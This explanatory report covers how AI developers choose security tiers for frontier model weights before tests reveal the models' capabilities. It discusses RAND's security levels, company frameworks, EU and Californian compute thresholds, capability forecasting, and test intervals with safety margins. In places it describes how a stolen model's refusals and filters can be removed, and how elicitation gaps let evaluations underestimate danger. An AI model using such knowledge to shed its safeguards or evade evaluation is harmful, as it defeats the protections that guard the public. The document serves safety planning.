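# Assigning AI models to security tiers when their capabilities are not yet known

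## Security tiers, and why a new model does not yet have one

Companies that build the most capable AI models protect them according to security tiers. A security tier is a named set of protections designed to stop a stated class of attacker from copying a model. The tier a model needs depends on what it can do, so one that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger protection than one that can only draft letters. Laboratories that handle pathogens also match their protections to the danger, but they usually know which pathogen they have. An AI developer learns what a new model can do only by testing it, so the model already exists and could be stolen before the developer knows which tier it needs.

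### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that cost but still needs computers to run the model, at a price RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights may reveal it.

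Weights are also unusually easy to secure. A later study, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrasts them with research know-how, which is held in source code, documents and people's heads and can be leaked in a short conversation. Weights are a single digital object, and those of the largest models fill terabytes, so a developer can at least try to monitor every copy. Even so, by early 2024 RAND had counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably.

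Theft matters so much because it defeats the other half of a developer's precautions, the deployment safeguards. These protect against misuse by people who use a model through its developer's service. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and close suspicious accounts. The filters and account checks work only because every request passes through the developer's servers, and a thief can run a stolen copy elsewhere. The trained-in refusals are stored in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can modify them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore treats a leak as a way to remove any safeguard, whether it was trained into the model or added outside it.

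Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, made the same distinction in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, separating deployment risks, which arise from people using a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing one. The beta edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, turned the distinction into a rule by basing release decisions on how dangerous a model was after mitigations and security requirements on how dangerous it was before them. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests could therefore qualify for release and still need heavy protection against theft.

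The security and deployment requirements also take effect at different times. For models that people could misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before it offers the model to outsiders, but its security condition also applies to further development. Security decisions therefore require an earlier assessment of what the model can do.

### Three systems of tiers

A capability threshold is a described ability for which a developer requires a stricter security tier. To set one, the developer identifies a way a model could contribute to severe harm, specifies the minimum ability a model would need to do so, and attaches protections to that ability. Tests then show whether a given model has it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine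 and commitments on weight security in eleven.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 covers systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous ability. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows a low level of autonomy. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Security at ASL-2 was meant to stop opportunistic attackers from stealing the model, while security at ASL-3 was meant to stop non-state attackers generally and to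 make theft significantly expensive for states.

Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 until it came close to needing it, because the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover known pathogens. By February 2026 the company had stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future levels, which version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls overly rigid. For future capabilities, Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument has to cover. It keeps the ASL labels for protections already in force.

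Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Critical means that a model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent. A High model needs security controls during development and deployment safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, version 2 left the responses to Critical unspecified. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI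 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google recommends one of RAND's security levels for each Critical Capability Level.

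### Ranking protection by the attacker

The three developers start from the model and ask how dangerous it is. RAND started from the thief. It interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), and defined a Security Level (SL) for each class:

- SL1 is likely to stop amateurs (OC1), including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 is likely to stop most professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2), where the attacker makes a moderate effort or has no particular target.
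- SL3 is likely to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), a mixed class that takes in terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 is likely to stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups (OC4), of a kind that the top countries can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), of which there are only a handful.

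Every level includes the controls of the levels below it. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and a company that has patched its software has done nothing to prevent bribery.

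The developers' tiers correspond roughly to this scale as follows. Google's entries are its own recommendations. The first two rows are approximate and are based on the attackers that Anthropic names.

| Developer | Threshold | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-2 | SL2 |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | SL3, without sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, for the whole industry | Novel chemical or biological weapons; automated research | Roughly SL4 |
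| OpenAI | High; Critical | The definitions set no RAND level |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation | SL2+ |
| Google | AI research substantially accelerated | SL3 |
| Google | AI research fully automated | SL4 |

Google added its own level, SL2+, which is SL2 with further measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and those working for a state, as Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history. So for the most familiar threshold, help with known biological weapons, the two developers independently chose security between SL2 and SL3.

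Google does not base its recommended tiers on danger alone. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattack, it concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but still recommends only SL2+ because defenders can adapt and heavier security slows research. Testing the model could not settle either judgement, because both depend on conditions outside it. Google also allows itself to accept security below the recommended level, for instance when that security matches what others apply to similar models.

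Similarly, Anthropic's third row shows what it thinks the whole industry should meet for novel weapons, which is roughly SL4. But for its own models at that threshold, version 3.0 of its plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

The levels are more settled as goals than as lists of measures. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Google adopts the goals but not the lists of measures.

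### The model's tier and the laboratory's tier

A security tier can mean either the protection a model's abilities call for or the protection a laboratory can actually provide. Anthropic acknowledged this ambiguity in a footnote to its 2023 policy, explaining that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of measures but that it was convenient to speak of "an ASL-3 model" as well. The company dropped the second usage in October 2024.

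A laboratory can start building security protections before its models need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protection, but the company began building it because it expected a later model to need it. It activated the standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI describes a similar move in June 2025, when it added security controls as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

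The dangerous case is the reverse, in which a model needs more security than its laboratory can provide. How common that is depends on how secure laboratories are now, and the evidence on this is poor. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gives an informal estimate that most are at SL2 to SL3.

Even "the laboratory's tier" is a simplification, because a company can protect some copies of its weights better than others. RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installation on a customer's premises. A thief needs to breach only the least secure one. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to pull them back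 into data centres. If a laboratory has SL3 data centres but a copy of a model's weights is on somebody's laptop, it does not have SL3 security for that model.

### One model, from plan to release

A hypothetical model, Model M, shows where the difficulty arises. Its developer works at a lower security tier and is preparing a higher one. The week numbers are invented.

- Week 0, plan. The developer decides how much computation and data to spend. No weights exist, and any tier is a forecast.
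- Week 10, training begins. The weights now exist, though at first they are useless.
- Weeks 10 to 28, intermediate copies. The developer saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy the work. Researchers take some of these copies away to experiment on.
- Weeks 20 to 32, tests. The early ones use intermediate copies. The fullest come after training ends in week 28.
- Week 32, tier decision. The developer concludes that Model M needs the higher tier.
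- Weeks 32 to 44, security upgrade. Engineers finish the stronger protections and move every copy behind them.
- Week 44, release.

From week 10 to week 32, Model M's weights exist but nobody knows their tier. During that time the model can already be in three of RAND's five settings: training, research and internal use. The developer has to store the copies under some set of protections, and the set it chooses is the provisional tier. RAND mentions in passing that a developer might apply stricter measures by default to risky models it has not yet assessed. A later section discusses whether it should.

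Published rules tend to apply to the later part of this timeline. Google does its main capability assessment before a new model's first release to outsiders, with lighter checks on various versions along the way. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it. The model's abilities had to be far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 was sufficient, or, if they had passed a threshold, the ASL-3 safeguards had to be in place. Checking either condition requires a test result, and Model M has none in week 15.

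Suppose that Model M gained the dangerous ability in week 24. It needed the higher tier from then on but did not get it until week 44. Those 20 weeks are its exposure window, the time a model spends under a lower tier than it needs. The developer does not know about the ability for the first eight weeks, and spends the other twelve building the higher tier's security measures. Twelve weeks is a short build time to assume, since RAND expected some measures near the top of its scale to take years.

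Week 24 may also be too late. An intermediate copy can look harmless, yet a thief could make it dangerous with a little more training. Anthropic's 2023 definition of an ASL-3 model allowed for this by including any model that could reach the threshold with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training. A copy's test results therefore set only a lower bound on the tier it needs.

In the summer of 2026, Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was in Model M's position. Its weights existed, but its security tier was undecided. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because Critical safeguards apply during development, OpenAI could not wait until release to settle the tier. eWeek reported that the company had paused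 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards.

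## Estimating the tier before training

In week 0, Model M is only a plan and a budget. Its developer knows how much computation it plans to use and how its earlier models performed, and it can ask its own researchers and outside forecasters what they expect. The developer has to estimate the tier from this evidence, because security measures that take twelve weeks to build will be late if work starts only when the test results arrive.

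### Planned computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the token through the network and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If Model M has 200 billion parameters and its developer plans to train it on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

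A developer can know how much compute a training run will use well in advance because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, chose to measure models by compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also called compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

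Companies use compute as a first filter too. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies may set a compute threshold below which a model can skip tests for dangerous capabilities. Specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, may need testing however little compute they used. Staff also look for training runs that could bring a large jump in ability by considering whether the model will lead the company's most capable series, whether new methods will use compute more efficiently, and what types of data the model will handle. If they expect it to be much more capable than existing models, they may work through the possible threats before training and recommend extra safeguards or changes to the training data.

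### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act makes this filter a legal presumption. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text that includes amendments up to July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission tells providers in its guidelines to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. Model M's developer would therefore have to notify the Commission by about week 2, eight weeks before any weights exist.

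The duties themselves begin when the model crosses the line. If Model M's developer spends its compute evenly over the 18 weeks of training, that happens between weeks 17 and 18, before the first capability tests in week 20. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against theft. Models with open weights are not exempt. The law thus requires a decision about security before any test has shown what the model can do, though it doesn't define "adequate" as a numbered security tier. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2,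 2026.

A provider can rebut the presumption only in exceptional cases. It must send its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. For a model that does not yet exist, the European Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores as evidence, such as scores extrapolated from smaller models. It also asks about the architecture, the data and the training methods. When it decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

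The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider cannot use safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, for example by arguing that its model is safe because it will refuse dangerous requests. This is the right rule for security, since someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

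The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the line as part of the same class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, sets its line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past that line, so this law also applies before the final model exists. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must also define their own thresholds for identifying capabilities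 that could pose a catastrophic risk, under a provision that METR quotes. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law has no rebuttal procedure, but it also does not presume that a model above the line is dangerous. Model M, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, is above the European line but well below the Californian one.

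Crossing either threshold obliges a developer to analyse the risk but does not assign the model a security tier. In Europe, the developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. According to METR's extract from that code, developers who follow it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities.

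### Why a fixed line goes out of date

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it, though it can do so without new legislation.

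Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold has to rise as the leading models use more compute. A security tier, however, depends on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute, so a threshold for the tier would have to fall. Raising the European threshold to keep up with the leading models could therefore make it a worse guide to which models need strong protection.

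OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that training compute can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI does not publish the compute figures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported scores of about 71% for GPT-4.5 and about 86% for GPT-5 when it reasoned at length without tools.

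OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for biological and chemical risk under the earlier version of its framework, but it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. A developer that ranked the two models by training compute alone would probably have given the stronger protection to GPT-4.5, despite its lower risk rating.

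According to Epoch, OpenAI had found a way to get better performance with less training compute. The company put more effort into the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason through a problem, and could apply them to a smaller base model. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary because those later stages would soon require a lot of compute too. Some of GPT-5's advantage comes from computation it uses while answering, which training totals leave out. A thief with enough chips could also run that computation.

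Compute is still somewhat useful for filtering out weak models. A developer can reasonably expect a general-purpose model trained with a thousandth of the usual compute to be weaker than the developer's best models. But the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows that compute cannot reliably rank two models near the frontier, where choosing a tier is hardest.

### Extrapolating from earlier models

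One remedy is to count better methods as extra compute. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. If a new model uses three times its predecessor's raw compute and better methods make each operation twice as productive, its effective compute is six times as high. But Anthropic measured effective compute by tracking how capabilities improved, which requires a trained model. Before training, the developer has to estimate the gain from new methods, usually by trying them on small models.

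Developers can accurately predict some properties of a large model from much smaller ones. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives the best-known example. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows. OpenAI fitted such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, earlier models had become worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

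Capability thresholds concern long, practical tasks, and success on these can rise suddenly even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. At 80% per step, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and at 95%, about 60% of the time. A moderate gain in a basic skill can therefore take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. This calculation assumes that the model cannot correct its mistakes, and a model that learns to do so could improve even faster.

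Developers could forecast Model M's score on a biology test perfectly and still not know whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers cannot yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability.

### Forecasts by developers and outside experts

People who know the plans for a model can weigh evidence that a curve leaves out. In 2023, Anthropic promised to forecast a model's capabilities internally before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next AI Safety Level (ASL). The forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board. Under the policy they were not "hard commitments", so a forecast of a 40% chance of reaching the next ASL would not have obliged the company to build anything.

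No developer appears to have published a forecast of this kind with a probability attached, or a record of how accurate its forecasts were. The closest public example is from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and said, without giving a number, that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It later activated them for Claude Opus 4. But one correct warning does not show that Anthropic's forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events it considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. A developer that gave the same warning before every model would eventually be right too. Checking calibration requires many numerical forecasts, including forecasts for models that stayed in the lower tier.

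Outside forecasters have a public record, and on AI it is poor. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025, it compared their predictions with what had happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

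| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups expected slower progress. The four questions are not independent, however, because a single mistake about the general pace of AI could explain the errors on all of them. A developer should do better than these forecasters because it forecasts one training run using its own data, while they were looking years ahead without access to any company's plans.

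In another 2025 study, the institute asked biosecurity experts when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most did not expect this before 2030. Testing with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. The experts were wrong about what existing models could do, a more basic error than misjudging the speed of progress. A developer can avoid this error by testing its latest model thoroughly before forecasting what the next one will be able to do.

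### A probability for each tier

A developer can combine this evidence into a simple calculation. Let E be Model M's expected effective compute and T the effective compute at which the dangerous ability is likely to appear, both as multiples of the predecessor's. Both are uncertain, so the developer gives each a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with widths s_E and s_T. The probability that Model M will pass the threshold is then

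P = Φ((log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T) / √(s_E² + s_T²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose Model M will use three times its predecessor's raw compute and better methods will double the effect, so E is 6. From tests of the predecessor, the developer estimates T at 10 for the higher tier and 100 for the tier above that. It thinks E could easily be wrong by a factor of two (s_E = 0.3) and T by a factor of three (s_T = 0.5). These inputs are invented, and the table shows how changing them affects the results.

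| Basis of the forecast | Lower tier | Higher tier | Tier above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute only (E = 3) | 82% | 18% | Under 1% |
| Better methods included (E = 6) | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| The same, with T uncertain by a factor of six (s_T = 0.8) | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| The same, after another doubling from new methods (E = 12) | 46% | 40% | 14% |

Leaving better methods out of the estimate cuts the chance that Model M needs more than the lower tier from 35% to 18%. Greater uncertainty about the threshold barely changes the chance that it needs the higher tier, but quadruples the chance that it needs the tier above that. The forecasting record is a reason to use the wider range. It may also be a reason to lower T, since the outside experts' errors on AI were all in the same direction.

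The developer should make a separate forecast for each dangerous ability, because a model needs the higher tier if it passes any one of the thresholds. If a model has a 40% chance of passing the biology threshold and a 20% chance of passing the cybersecurity threshold, its chance of passing at least one is between 40% and 60%. That chance would be 52% if the two were independent, but they probably are not, since a generally stronger model is likely to be better at both.

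Several kinds of evidence should make the developer revise the forecast before training begins:

- Better elicitation shows that the predecessor is closer to the threshold than its first tests suggested. T falls, and halving it raises the chance of passing that threshold as much as doubling E would.
- The developer enlarges the budget or adds a longer final stage of training. E rises.
- Small trial runs with the new methods give consistent results. E becomes less uncertain, and may move in either direction.
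- Another company's model, with similar effective compute, passes a comparable threshold or clearly fails to. T moves down or up.
- The developer adds specialised biology data or filters it out. General trends then become a poor guide to T in biology, which needs a new estimate.

The developer gets its first direct evidence about Model M by testing partly trained copies once training starts. Until then, it has to use these probabilities to decide how much security to build. Even a 10% chance of needing the higher tier may justify early work, depending on how bad it would be to build too little security or too much.

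## Setting test intervals and safety margins during training

Once training starts, Model M's developer can test the copies it saves along the way. A thorough test takes weeks, so the developer cannot test every copy, and the model keeps improving during and between tests. The developer therefore has to choose a test interval, meaning how far the model may advance before the next test. It also has to choose a safety margin, which companies' policies call a buffer. This is the gap between the capability at which a test triggers and the capability threshold. If the margin is too small for the interval, the model can pass one test and cross the threshold before the next.

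### Anthropic's 2023 scheme

In 2023, Anthropic promised to test for the next AI Safety Level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in tools and in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), which can make a finished model more capable. As a safety margin, it aimed to design tests that would trigger while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold.

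Let T be the effective compute at which the model reaches the threshold. The tests trigger at T/6, or about 0.17T. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just before that point, so the model passes and trains for a full interval. The next test is due at 4 × T/6, or about 0.67T. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches T. Anthropic made the margin larger than the interval so that training could continue during testing.

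How long a safety margin of 1.5 times current compute lasts depends on when the test is due. A developer that uses compute at a steady rate reaches 1.5 times its current total after training for half as long again, so testers have four weeks to finish a test due after eight weeks of training, but only one week if it is due after two.

By the same reasoning, the margin must be at least i × d × g, where i is the interval, d is the growth in effective compute during testing, and g is any gain from new methods since the last test. Anthropic's figures allow for 4 × 1.5 × 1, so they cover a gain from new methods only if testing finishes early.

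### How the margin can fail

Suppose the developer believes its tests trigger at T/6, but they really trigger at T/3, so the margin is 3x. A model can clear a test at just under 0.33T and not be due for another until 1.33T. The last third of the training between the two tests would then take place above the threshold.

Even a correct margin can fail if researchers find a better post-training method, meaning a way to improve a model after its main training. Suppose the tests do trigger at T/6 and the model reaches 0.67T on schedule. Researchers then discover a method that helps as much as doubling the compute, so the same weights perform like a model at 1.33T. The test due at 0.67T will trigger, but the model is already over the threshold. The method also works on older copies, including stolen ones, so a copy saved at 0.5T can now reach the threshold.

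| Case | Tests trigger at | Next test, at worst | Room for further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.17T | 0.67T | 1.5x |
| Real margin is 3x | 0.33T | 1.33T | None |
| New methods worth 2x | 0.17T | 0.67T, performing like 1.33T | None |
| Real margin is 3x, interval cut to 2x | 0.33T | 0.67T | 1.5x |

Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need the 2x interval in the last row.

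For Model M, a smaller margin would give the developer months less warning. The model will end up with six times its predecessor's effective compute, and it gains the dangerous ability in week 24, after 14 of its 18 weeks of training. If effective compute rises steadily during training, T is about 4.7 times the predecessor's level, so the predecessor is at 0.21T. With a true margin of 6x, the predecessor itself triggers the tests, which warns the developer before Model M has any weights and leaves time for the twelve-week security upgrade. With a true margin of 3x, the predecessor clears the tests, and the next test is not due until Model M reaches four times the predecessor's effective compute in week 22, two weeks before it crosses the threshold.

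### Why developers cannot easily measure the margin

To make a test trigger at T/6, a developer has to know how a model will score when it is still far short of the threshold. The developer can use tasks easier than the dangerous one or accept a lower success rate. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) describes one method, in which testers run the model several times on tasks of graded difficulty and plot its success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which that rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. The result is repeatable, but the developer still has to work out how much more compute the model would need to reach the threshold.

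Misjudging how fast a capability grows can greatly shrink the safety margin. In the earlier example of a task whose ten steps must all go right, suppose a model at the threshold T completes the task half the time. If the error rate per step halves with every fourfold rise in compute, a model at T/6 completes the task about 17% of the time, so the developer sets the trigger at that score, expecting a 6x margin. But if the error rate really halves with every doubling, a model at T/6 succeeds less than 1% of the time and reaches 17% only at about 0.41T, which leaves a margin of less than 2.5x.

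In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x margin. It had used observations and rough estimates because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It thought this posed little risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

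Partly trained copies are also hard to test fairly. They are still in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and have not been through the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and use tools. A copy may therefore have the relevant knowledge but fail a test because it does not answer the question. Anthropic also warned that performance might not rise in proportion to compute in the middle of a run. One likely reason is that developers often keep high-quality data for the end of pretraining. A copy taken two-thirds of the way through has not been trained on that data, so it may perform worse than a model whose training was planned to stop at that point.

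Anthropic promised to fine-tune copies of a partly trained model before testing them. It expected to improve the procedure later, for example by adjusting task difficulty to allow for the unfinished training. It said it might fully fine-tune these copies at higher safety levels. That would give a fairer result but take longer, and the original model would normally keep training in the meantime.

Even when a model is finished, it takes time to elicit the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. In 2024, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. But if the missing techniques would have helped as much as doubling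 the compute, a test designed to trigger at T/6 would trigger at T/3, which is the 3x failure in the table.

Some evidence takes longer to collect than any safety margin can allow for. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to test whether its models gave people practical help with biology. In 2026, it reported that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Gains from post-training

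In the early 2020s, researchers found many cheap ways to improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five types of technique: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task), choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. To compare them, they calculated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. On benchmarks, most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

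Under the general rule, a scheme with a 4x test interval and a 1.5x allowance for testing would need a 30x margin to also absorb a new 5x gain between tests. But a developer should rarely face a surprise that large, because its testers already use the techniques they know about. Only techniques that appear after the test, or that the testers left out, reduce the margin. The gains also vary by task, so a method that greatly improves a model's coding may do little for its advice on laboratory work. Davidson and colleagues drew on existing results and did not run their own experiments.

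Later examples show that post-training still makes a large difference. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the team behind an openly available model called OLMoE Instruct raised its average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48 between two versions, leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. The essay does not convert this gain into compute, so developers cannot compare it directly with a 6x margin or use it to set one. Interconnects also argues that larger models can absorb a wider range of such changes. If so, results from small models may understate what post-training can add to the most capable ones.

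Developers have also increased post-training compute much faster than pretraining compute, as Epoch AI noted in its comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This affects test intervals because post-training began as a small share of total compute. If it accounts for 2% of a model's compute and the developer increases it tenfold, the total rises by only 18%. The model might become far more capable with much less than a fourfold rise in raw compute. Once post-training takes up a large share, as Epoch AI expected it soon would, growth in raw compute should again be some warning of these gains.

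Effective compute is supposed to include better methods, but in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining. The company had no metric for improvements after pretraining, so it used elapsed time to account for them. This works well if improvements arrive at a steady pace, but six months could bring one minor refinement or a new way of training models to reason.

A developer can retest its own model when a better method appears, but it cannot retest a stolen copy or stop a thief from improving it. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it allowed headroom for the possibility that a thief might take the model in the months after testing and improve it with methods available to a moderately resourced group. It added that such gains were very difficult to estimate.

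### What replaced the fixed figures

In 2024, Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme, with tests it called "early warning evaluations". Passing them would signal that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it came within one of these intervals of the critical level.

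If Google's tests triggered at exactly T/6, a model that just missed the trigger would next be tested at T, leaving no margin for training to continue while the testers worked. To be confident of triggering in time, Google would have had to set its tests to trigger somewhat earlier. If they triggered at T/9, the next test would come at 0.67T, as in Anthropic's scheme.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual practice at the time as setting a safety margin in either effective compute or months. A margin in months is easier to use and covers all kinds of progress. But it relies on a forecast of how fast the model will improve, so it gives less protection when progress speeds up.

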